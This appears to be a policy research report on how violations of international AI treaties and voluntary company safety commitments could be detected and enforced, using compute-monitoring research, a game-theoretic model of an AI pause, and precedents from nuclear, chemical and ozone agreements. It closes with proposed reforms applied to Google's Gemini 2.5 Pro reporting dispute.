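Monitoring often produces evidence that fits both a breach and an innocent explanation. Suppose a treaty limits training runs, and the sensors at a declared data centre show it using 15 per cent more power than the reported work should need. The cause could be a prohibited run, an inefficient program or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe ways to proceed.

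The inspectors would first ask for clarification. The operator might reply that a cooling failure had made the equipment less efficient, and produce the repair records. Arms-control researchers have recommended a permanent commission of experts for such questions, so that states don't need to set one up during a dispute.

If the explanation didn't fit, the inspectors could begin a focused investigation. They might re-run a larger sample of the data centre's work and interview more of its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, does something similar when it has a facility's whole inventory counted again. The cost and inconvenience of such investigations also give operators a reason to keep accurate records.

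The third option is more intrusive verification. Automated checks would normally report only whether the work complied, to protect the operator's secrets. The two states could now agree to let the checks reveal more, and then to let people read the declarations, starting with employees who already worked on the project. Eventually, inspectors might read the code themselves, which would settle much of the doubt but give up the confidentiality that had made the treaty acceptable.

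In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of the chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips, but it wouldn't affect a secret data centre. The pause could also be very expensive for a state that had done nothing wrong.

If the evidence remained ambiguous, the other parties could impose or threaten a partial penalty. For instance, if the penalty for an established breach were 100, and the evidence made a breach 30 per cent likely, they might impose a penalty of 30. This is meant to deter a state from committing one large violation as a series of small ones, each with a plausible excuse. However, it would sometimes penalise innocent states, and a state that expected many false alarms might refuse to sign.

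A state could also refuse to cooperate with the investigation. Baker and his co-authors suggest that a treaty could make refusal a violation of its procedures, and note that nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a state refuses. Such a rule seems more useful than partial penalties because it turns an ambiguous case into one that is easy to judge. The voluntary company agreements have no similar rule, so when Google didn't answer a journalist's question about its testers, its silence didn't formally count as a breach or as evidence of one.

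### Whose breach was it?

Even clear proof of a prohibited training run may not show who is responsible. For example, a customer in another country might have used a shell company to rent the computing power from a cloud provider. The provider might say it didn't know what the customer was doing, and the government of the country where the chips are might say it didn't know about the provider or the customer.

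The evidence needed differs for each party. Power readings can show that a run took place, but not who ordered it. The provider's payment and identity records could lead to the customer if the provider checked who the customer really was. Showing that the government was involved would probably take documents, intelligence or a witness. Baker and colleagues point out that the officials who ordered or discussed a violation would know about it, which is one reason to include them in interviews and whistleblower programmes.

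*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, only two of which would require computing providers to check their customers' identities. Without such checks, a state could break a treaty by acting through a private customer and deny any connection to it.

A treaty could avoid part of this problem by making each state responsible for all large-scale computing on its territory. Inspectors would then only have to establish where the run took place. The state would have a strong reason to supervise its cloud providers, but it might be punished for a run it had tried to prevent. The response should therefore probably depend on what the state did once it learned of the run.

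### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size a control stops working, which they call its "enforcement breaking point". The kind of treaty they study sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and requires control of everything above it. As developers find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, the threshold has to fall, and inspectors must look for smaller and smaller sites.

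They divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing prohibited use of chips in monitored data centres, making sure new chips end up in such centres, and finding any existing chips that a state has hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor chips individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them.

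Finding hidden chips is where they expect enforcement to fail first. They measure a site by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would provide the same computing power:

- At about 10,000 H100s, a site uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Satellites can usually find it.
- At 1,000, its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
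- At 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest sites.

Sales records and company documents can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it identified the data centres of only 15 per cent. It had looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If one state could gather all of those, they could still fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

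The figure of 10,000 assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. The figure also rests on a single public analysis, in which a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

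This supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. It also suggests that delay would make inspectors' work harder later, because they may have to find every chip sold before tracking begins.

Most of this research doesn't cover what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave this out, Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their report, and Wasil and colleagues leave it to future work. Baker and colleagues go a little further, but spend only about a page on their five options. How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation depends on the planned response, which the literature covers in far less detail than detection.

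### Why the time to respond can shrink

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan imagines two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. If one secretly continues, the other responds by restarting its own programme once it detects the breach. That response is useful only if it comes before the cheat has gained a decisive lead.

The follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later can therefore do the same research faster. After 12 months of honest pausing, it would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months,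 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

To work out how much monitoring this requires, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does respond in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 per cent, since at 32 per cent the average payoff from cheating is about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2).

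In the model, inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. If the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of a finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent,

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Halving the time to respond, w, doubles the required rate of findings, m. But monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, which is enough only if w is at least 6.9 months.

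| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs (a race gives 1) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The time to respond falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has cheated.

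The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement hold until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. If restarting took two months, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. The process that Baker and colleagues describe, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, could easily add another two months before the restart began.

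More evenly matched countries have less time. At the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind would catch up in only 4.4 months, so the agreement couldn't begin at the original monitoring cost. But an agreement that also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and doesn't claim to predict how long a real treaty would last. He assumes that every finding is true and public, which leaves out the ambiguous signals that take up much of an inspector's time. He counts only the money spent on monitoring, although a state may worry more about giving away secrets.

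The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still reach the most advanced stage first. If only that stage mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating.

Monitoring can deter a state from cheating without reliably stopping it. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Lowering that to 10 per cent would take an initial rate of 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The lower standard would do little to reassure a government that thinks its rival is reckless.

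Greater danger can also make the threat to restart a race less believable. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan uses the 80 per cent chance from the scenario behind his simulation, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. Under this assumption, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

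The time available to detect cheating would still shrink with different numbers, as long as computing power keeps growing during a pause and a secret programme can use it. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production, which would slow that growth. Gan suggests that a treaty could also tighten its detection deadline over time or schedule an earlier end to the pause. In his example, a fixed one-year deadline would be short enough if the follower began cheating on the first day. But if it began at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, within the deadline, the follower would already be ahead.

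## How have other treaties and industry codes dealt with violations?

The four cases below, all from older agreements, had different outcomes. Illegal emissions of an ozone-destroying gas fell soon after scientists exposed them, but Iran and Syria resisted much heavier pressure for years. A chemical industry code without penalties seems to have changed little.

### "After Detection—What?"

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in January 1961 with the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" Governments were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting how to respond to violations. His point can be written as the inequality for when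 a party gains by breaking a promise.

Iklé also explained why the injured side might do little, as Roberts (2001) describes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The injured government may have long-term plans that involve the violator, and those plans can seem more important than a past breach. It can't count on world opinion, because people forget quickly. The violator can also prepare for the reaction and try to discourage, get around or absorb it, for example by exploiting the weaknesses of an international organisation.

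Responding to a violation also has drawbacks for the injured side. Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation from before the agreement from measures that leave the violator worse off. As an invented example, suppose a secret test programme is worth 10 to a state if nobody discovers it. If the other side discovers it and merely resumes its own tests, the violator gains nothing. Cheating is then worthwhile unless detection is certain. Iklé summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the other side also built up its forces enough to leave the violator with a net loss of 5, cheating would be worthwhile only when the chance of detection was below two-thirds. But a build-up also means higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race for the injured side, so it has a reason to choose a weaker response.

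This reasoning applies most strongly to agreements that the cheat never valued. But a state that gains a lot from mutual restraint loses something when the restraint ends, so the threat to restart a race can deter cheating in Gan's model of an AI pause.

A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, fits Iklé's argument well. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one stood far inland. Koch, Scheber and Guthe write in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) that the Soviets expected the United States to see the radar, but built it anyway because they assumed the American response would be acceptable. The United States demanded its removal for more than six years, and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

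Koch and her co-authors also studied Germany after the First World War, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. In those three cases, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the agreement than the enforcers cared about upholding it. The radar dispute was the only case that ended in peaceful compliance, and also the only purely bilateral one. They acknowledge that they picked cases in which deterrence had failed, so their study can't show how often deterrence works.

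Roberts adds that a breach of an agreement among many states may threaten only a few of them. This reason mattered less in 1961, when the main concern was two superpowers watching each other. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear breaches, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments that don't want to act can also dispute the evidence. American allies had become wary of US accusations after Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxic weapons in Asia.

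### Two theories of compliance

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought Iklé was often wrong to assume that violators weigh the gains and losses of breaking an agreement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states tend to keep their agreements. Reconsidering every decision takes governments time and effort, so officials mostly follow a rule once it exists. States also help write the treaties they join, and usually don't accept terms that conflict with their interests.

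Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have proved this. They point out that nobody could say how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption as more useful for improving compliance than its opposite, which directs attention to sanctions that are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

One view of treaty compliance, which political scientists call the managerial school, is that many breaches aren't deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or expertise to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed. Its proposed remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. On this view, punishment makes little sense for a state that is trying to comply, and retaliation can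 damage cooperation on other matters. A treaty can also do its job despite some breaches, as long as overall compliance is "acceptable" to its members.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States may keep most of their promises because they promise what they were going to do anyway. The authors imagine a school-board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district with plenty of rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier music.

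Downs and his co-authors focus on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. They illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more in the short run if only the other does. The threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of suspending it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Deeper agreements therefore need heavier penalties, and beyond some depth even permanent suspension is not enough.

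They find a similar pattern in world trade. As trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation easier. A country accused of a violation could previously block a ruling against it, but under the new World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

The enforcement school's weak point is measuring how deep a treaty is, which requires estimating what states would have done without it. Downs and his co-authors call their own measures crude. They admit that some late Cold War arms treaties made large cuts without strong enforcement provisions, but argue that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so its earlier plans are a poor baseline. They may be right, but this kind of argument makes the theory hard to refute.

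The two schools also disagree about why oil tanker rules eventually worked. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little effect. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists credit transparency, because an inspector in port can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and his co-authors reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem necessary. Ports could threaten detention credibly only because the new rule was easy to check.

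### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for its nuclear material. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed two secret sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if continued long enough, material for a bomb.

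The inspectors hadn't found Natanz because their system focused on sites that states had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that this older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though no state built a weapon before its programme was discovered or abandoned. The stronger system that followed lets inspectors investigate suspect sites far more easily and has had no known major failure.

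At first, Iran's case had some of the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe. Under its original terms with the IAEA, Iran didn't have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But inspectors soon discovered that Iran had also imported uranium and carried out nuclear experiments without reporting them. In November 2003 the IAEA described 18 years of concealment, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

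The IAEA's board criticised Iran but didn't send the case to the UN Security Council, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a pause in enrichment. Iklé's first reason for restraint applied here, since a promising long-term policy seemed more important than punishing a past breach. Iran paused for a while but resumed some of the work in 2005. The board then formally found it in non-compliance, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, 52 months after the disclosure. *Averting Catastrophe*, an analysis of responses to nuclear proliferation, finds frequent and strong reluctance to impose serious sanctions, including in the Security Council.

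Iran had about 160 centrifuges in place at Natanz when inspectors visited in early 2003, and about 19,000 across its sites a decade later. Sanctions and negotiations then produced a deal in 2015 that strictly limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Under the deal's unusual "snapback" penalty, the old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. The mechanism works much like the trade rule that Downs and his co-authors describe.

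The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the permitted 3.67 per cent and fairly close to weapons grade. The European parties didn't trigger snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, until August 2025, about six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China called the move invalid. At that point the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

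The enforcement school explains the Iran case better than the managerial school, but severe penalties didn't resolve it either. Sanctions probably helped to bring Iran into negotiations before 2015. But a penalty encourages compliance only if complying ends it, so sanctions became a much weaker incentive once the United States reimposed its own while Iran was complying.

### Syria and chemical weapons

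Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries supplied ships, money and destruction plants to get rid of them. Managerialists can cite this help as evidence for their view, while enforcers can cite the threat of air strikes. Koch and her co-authors find that the prospect of military action may be the most effective way to get resistant governments to comply.

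However, Syria had not declared everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. Investigators for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia, which had already joined China in vetoing sanctions, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

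The convention's members got around the veto in June 2018 by giving the OPCW itself the power to identify attackers. In April 2020 its new team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

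The suspension came about four years after the attacks. It counts as loss of a benefit, the fifth step on the response scale, and the members had never done this to a state before. Losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting to survive a civil war, and Syria still didn't give a full account. The violation began to be corrected only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, when the new government invited inspectors back and promised to help them find what remained.

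The case also shows that a violator's ally can block a response that the evidence supports. The OPCW could act without the Security Council because it decides by majority vote, but it could impose only a mild penalty.

### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol bans substances that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. One of them is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Countries had to end nearly all production by 2010, so emissions should have kept falling after that as the remaining gas leaked from old foam and equipment.

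In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since about 2012. They had measured the gas in the atmosphere, so they didn't need permission from the country responsible. Within about two months, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China.

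The international response was mild. At their meeting in November 2018, the protocol's members expressed concern, asked for more information and urged countries to stop illegal production, but they didn't formally find China in breach. China's own response was tougher, with factory inspections, closures and some prosecutions. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China fell sharply. The timing and location of the drop both fit the explanation that exposure caused it, though the timing alone wouldn't prove it.

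This is probably the best example of a mild response that worked. The protocol's fund, which has paid developing countries, including China, to switch to other chemicals, is also evidence for the managerial school's view. The Chinese government had little reason to defend the factories, which had alternatives.

The enforcement school can reply that a shallow agreement shouldn't need heavy penalties. In 1996 Downs and his co-authors cited the protocol as a shallow agreement because most of the early cuts came before it was ratified. Their evidence concerned the original agreement, though, and the later bans in developing countries may have demanded more. The factories also faced penalties from their own government. International exposure seems to have worked by getting the attention of an authority that could punish the violators.

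Scientists took about five years to publish evidence of the rise in emissions. The monitoring stations covered only part of the world, so scientists might have taken much longer to locate a similar source far from any station.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry worried about its reputation and new regulation. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

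In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database of the hazardous chemical releases that plants must report, and adjusted for each plant's size and type. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than their peers. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

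King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, and concluded that industry codes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. The industry association didn't publish individual members' performance. It had the power to expel companies but isn't known to have expelled any for breaking the codes in the period they studied. A poor performer could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes. In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

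These comparisons are evidence against the idea that peer pressure alone will make members outperform other companies. They don't prove that any particular company broke the code, since a member could improve slowly and still follow every required procedure. Members may also have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Pollution is only one of the programme's aims, so the results give little evidence about whether it prevented accidents.

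For more than a decade, the American association's code relied mainly on companies' own assessments. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification and to publish members' results.

| Case | Who detected the breach | Delay | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, undeclared nuclear work | An opposition group, then inspectors | 52 months from disclosure to first UN sanctions | Negotiation, sanctions, a deal, air strikes, sanctions again | Limits from 2016 to 2019; unresolved when UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
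| Syria, chemical attacks and hidden stocks | International investigators | About four years from the Ltamenah attacks to suspension | Loss of voting rights | No full account until the government fell |
| CFC-11 | Atmospheric scientists | About five years from the rise to its publication | International concern, Chinese inspections and prosecutions | Emissions back near their earlier level by 2019 |
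| Responsible Care | Academics using government data | About 12 years from the programme's start to the study | Peer pressure, later outside certification | Members improved more slowly than non-members |

### Which theory do the cases support?

Each theory seems right about a different kind of breach. Exposure and dialogue worked for CFC-11, where correction cost little and the government was able and willing to control the factories. They failed in Iran and Syria, whose governments thought they had a great deal to lose. Ambiguity and lack of capacity explain little of what either country did.

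But the enforcement school can't claim these two cases as successes. Iran endured years of sanctions, and Assad's government survived two rounds of American missile strikes. A penalty has to exceed the violator's gain, and when a government believes its survival depends on a weapon, other states may have no large enough penalty that they are willing to impose. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that inspectors' exposure of North Korea's violations gave other states legitimate grounds to respond, but couldn't stop it from leaving the treaty and building weapons.

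The selection of cases is also unfair to Chayes and Chayes. They claim only that breaches are often unintentional, and a minor breach, such as a late report that an official fixes after a phone call, doesn't become famous. They may well be right about the routine business of most treaties.

AI companies fit this pattern, since they have published safety frameworks but loosened their pledges to hold back dangerous models. Those pledges are what Downs and his co-authors call deep. Responsible Care is the closest match for the Seoul commitments because it was also a voluntary code for companies that hoped to protect their reputation and avoid stricter rules.

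### What carries over to AI

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews non-compliance in nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements to draw lessons for AI. Its subjects include verification, enforcement and adapting to rapid technological change. The older agreements are more helpful on verification than on enforcement or adaptation.

Few companies make advanced AI chips, which helps inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) identifies points where governments could control the chips, from the factory to the customer who rents computing power. (One of the authors works for PauseAI.) In this respect, AI is easier to inspect than chemical weapons, because chlorine is a common industrial product and nobody could track every container.

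A rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2010 was strong evidence of a violation, because almost nobody had a legal reason to produce the gas. Buildings, heat and electricity use can reveal a large AI project, but they are weaker evidence of a violation because data centres have many legal uses. In this respect AI is more like biological weapons, where, as Roberts notes, the line between permitted and prohibited work is murky.

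Baker thinks that with enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what they compute, the main problems of verifying AI rules would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He also found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen them. This history supports starting with an incomplete system, but the argument is weaker if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

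The tanker rules suggest a way to make some promises easier to verify. Inspectors could enforce a requirement for separate ballast tanks when they couldn't enforce a limit on discharges. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a company has hired an outside auditor than whether it has kept a model's risks below a threshold. But a company could hire the auditor and still release a dangerous model, whereas a tanker with separate tanks has much less oily water to discharge.

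Speed is the most serious difference between these cases and AI. The first penalties took about four years in both Iran and Syria, whereas Gan's model of an AI pause allows 12 months at most. Even the response in the relatively successful CFC-11 case would have been far too slow. The ozone layer could recover from a few years of illegal emissions, but a lead in AI might not be reversible. Snapback shows that governments can agree on a penalty in advance and protect it from a veto. However, the European governments waited about six years to file the complaint that triggered it, and the penalty took effect 30 days later.

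Treaties that put their duties on states, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do, can still reach private companies, which do most frontier AI work. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors, the OPCW inspects chemical companies, and China dealt with the CFC-11 factories under its own law. But the Chinese government had little stake in a few foam makers, whereas rivalry gives governments a reason to protect their AI companies.

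AI also lacks an agreed line between what is allowed and what isn't. Nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and the Montreal Protocol lists each banned substance by name. For AI, Al Ramiah and her co-authors favour a limit on the computing power used in training, because it is easy to count. The limit would have to fall as training methods improve, so they suggest that experts revise it regularly, using tests that show when a smaller training run has matched an earlier, larger one.

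A moving limit would create disputes that the older treaties largely avoid. A company could begin a training run that was legal and finish it after the limit had fallen, and a state could accuse the experts of lowering the limit to hurt its industry. Agreeing on a limit also doesn't settle how to respond when someone exceeds it. The 2015 deal set Iran's enrichment limit at 3.67 per cent, and although nobody doubted that 60 per cent was above it, the parties still took years to decide what to do.

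## What stronger responses have been proposed, and would they work?

The most useful reforms for company promises are fairly modest. They would set a firm deadline and require an outside body to say publicly whether the company met it. These reforms would probably have settled the Gemini dispute in about a month. Treaty proposals go much further, with measures up to military strikes on data centres, but the most detailed one lets the United States and China block any ruling against themselves.

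### Promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments use clear wording, suit the company making them and let the public verify what the company did. In the documented cases, companies often argued that the text allowed what they had done, and clear wording would remove that defence. For example, instead of promising to report on its models, a company could promise to publish its safety tests and the names of its outside testers on the day it first releases a model to the public.

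Tailoring promises to each company would also remove the defence that a promise doesn't apply to it. All 16 White House signatories accepted essentially the same commitments, although some hardly develop models. A separate set of 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

Precise wording doesn't help much if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was about as clear as such promises get, but Anthropic still dropped it. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete model weights. It announced in general terms that it was removing hard unilateral commitments, but didn't mention that one.

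A notice period would do more than careful drafting to stop a company from raising a threshold just before a finished model crosses it. For example, a company could be allowed to loosen a safeguard only for models whose training began at least six months after it announced the change. Companies could object that they would be stuck with outdated tests as testing methods improve, but they could add a better test at any time because the notice period would apply only to loosening. People would still argue about which changes count as loosening.

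### A body that has to publish its findings

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. Nobody has the job of judging whether a company has kept its Seoul promises, either.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent, independent secretariat for the AI summits, to take over work now done by whichever government is hosting. Between summits, its staff would follow up with companies on their commitments. When a company released a frontier model, the staff could check whether it had notified the relevant authorities, shared its risk assessments and given outside assessors access. The paper presents this as manageable on the grounds that most big jumps in capability come only every one to two years. That seems optimistic, since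 Google went from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 in less than a year.

The secretariat would need a duty to publish a finding on every credible complaint by a set date. Private conversations with companies wouldn't change much, because UK AISI already has those. A minister who wants to keep a company's cooperation can avoid commenting on a breach, but a secretariat with this duty couldn't. The secretariat would also help with the collective-action problem, since governments would share its cost and none would have to accuse a company alone.

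The weak point is that the company would still hold the evidence. The commitments could therefore treat refusing to answer the secretariat as a breach in itself, as Baker and his co-authors suggest for treaties.

### Making a breach expensive

A deadline for correction would require a company found to have broken a commitment to fix the breach by a set date. This would address commitments that slip indefinitely, as when xAI missed its own date for a revised safety framework and nobody was responsible for setting another. But a company could miss the new deadline too if missing it had no consequences.

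Removing a company from the list of signatories is the easiest penalty to introduce because it doesn't require a new law. It would stop companies from gaining reputation from a promise they haven't kept, as Mistral and Z.ai could while their frameworks were missing. The main objection is that an expelled company has no promises left to keep. Suspension is better because the company can return by correcting the breach.

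Government contracts are worth more to a company than a place on a list, so losing them would make a breach less profitable. However, a government that depends on a company's products would also hurt itself by ending those contracts, and Britain had a new partnership with Google within months of the Gemini dispute. Withholding new contracts until the company corrects the breach is a more believable threat than cancelling existing ones.

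American agencies can already bar a contractor, generally for up to three years, for offences such as fraud or for seriously violating a contract. A broken voluntary promise wouldn't obviously qualify. The surest way to make it qualify would be to write the promise into the contract, which would also give the government an ordinary legal claim if the company broke it.

If promises are turned into law, as California has partly done, companies are no longer free to drop them. The law can also give officials the power to demand evidence. But a law based on a vague promise will also be vague, as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex suggests, so the wording has to be made clearer first. Legislation also needs a political majority, which most of the other reforms don't.

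### How this would have worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro

One hypothetical design combines these reforms. A company must publish a safety report naming its outside testers on the day the public can first use a model, however it is labeled. If the report is missing, the secretariat writes to the company the next day. The company has five days to explain, the secretariat has ten more to publish a finding, and the company then has 14 days to correct any breach. If it doesn't, the secretariat suspends it, and the participating governments sign no new contracts with it until it complies.

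| Date in 2025 | Step under the design | What Google actually did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The report is due | Released the model without a report |
| 26 March | The secretariat asks for an explanation | Published nothing |
| 31 March | The explanation is due | Gave its "experimental" defence publicly on 3 April |
| 10 April | The secretariat publishes a finding of breach | Had still published no report |
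| 24 April | The correction is due | Had published a model card on 16 April, with little on safety tests and no testers named |
| 25 April | Suspension begins | Added a longer document on 28 April, still without names |
| Late August | Suspension ends | Named its outside testers |

Google's "experimental" defence would have failed immediately, because the promise would cover any public use. By 24 April, the only remaining dispute would have been over a thin section on safety tests and a few missing names. Google probably wouldn't have accepted four months of suspension to keep those names private, since it actually disclosed them when a magazine was about to report on the matter. It would likely have made a full correction in about one month instead of five.

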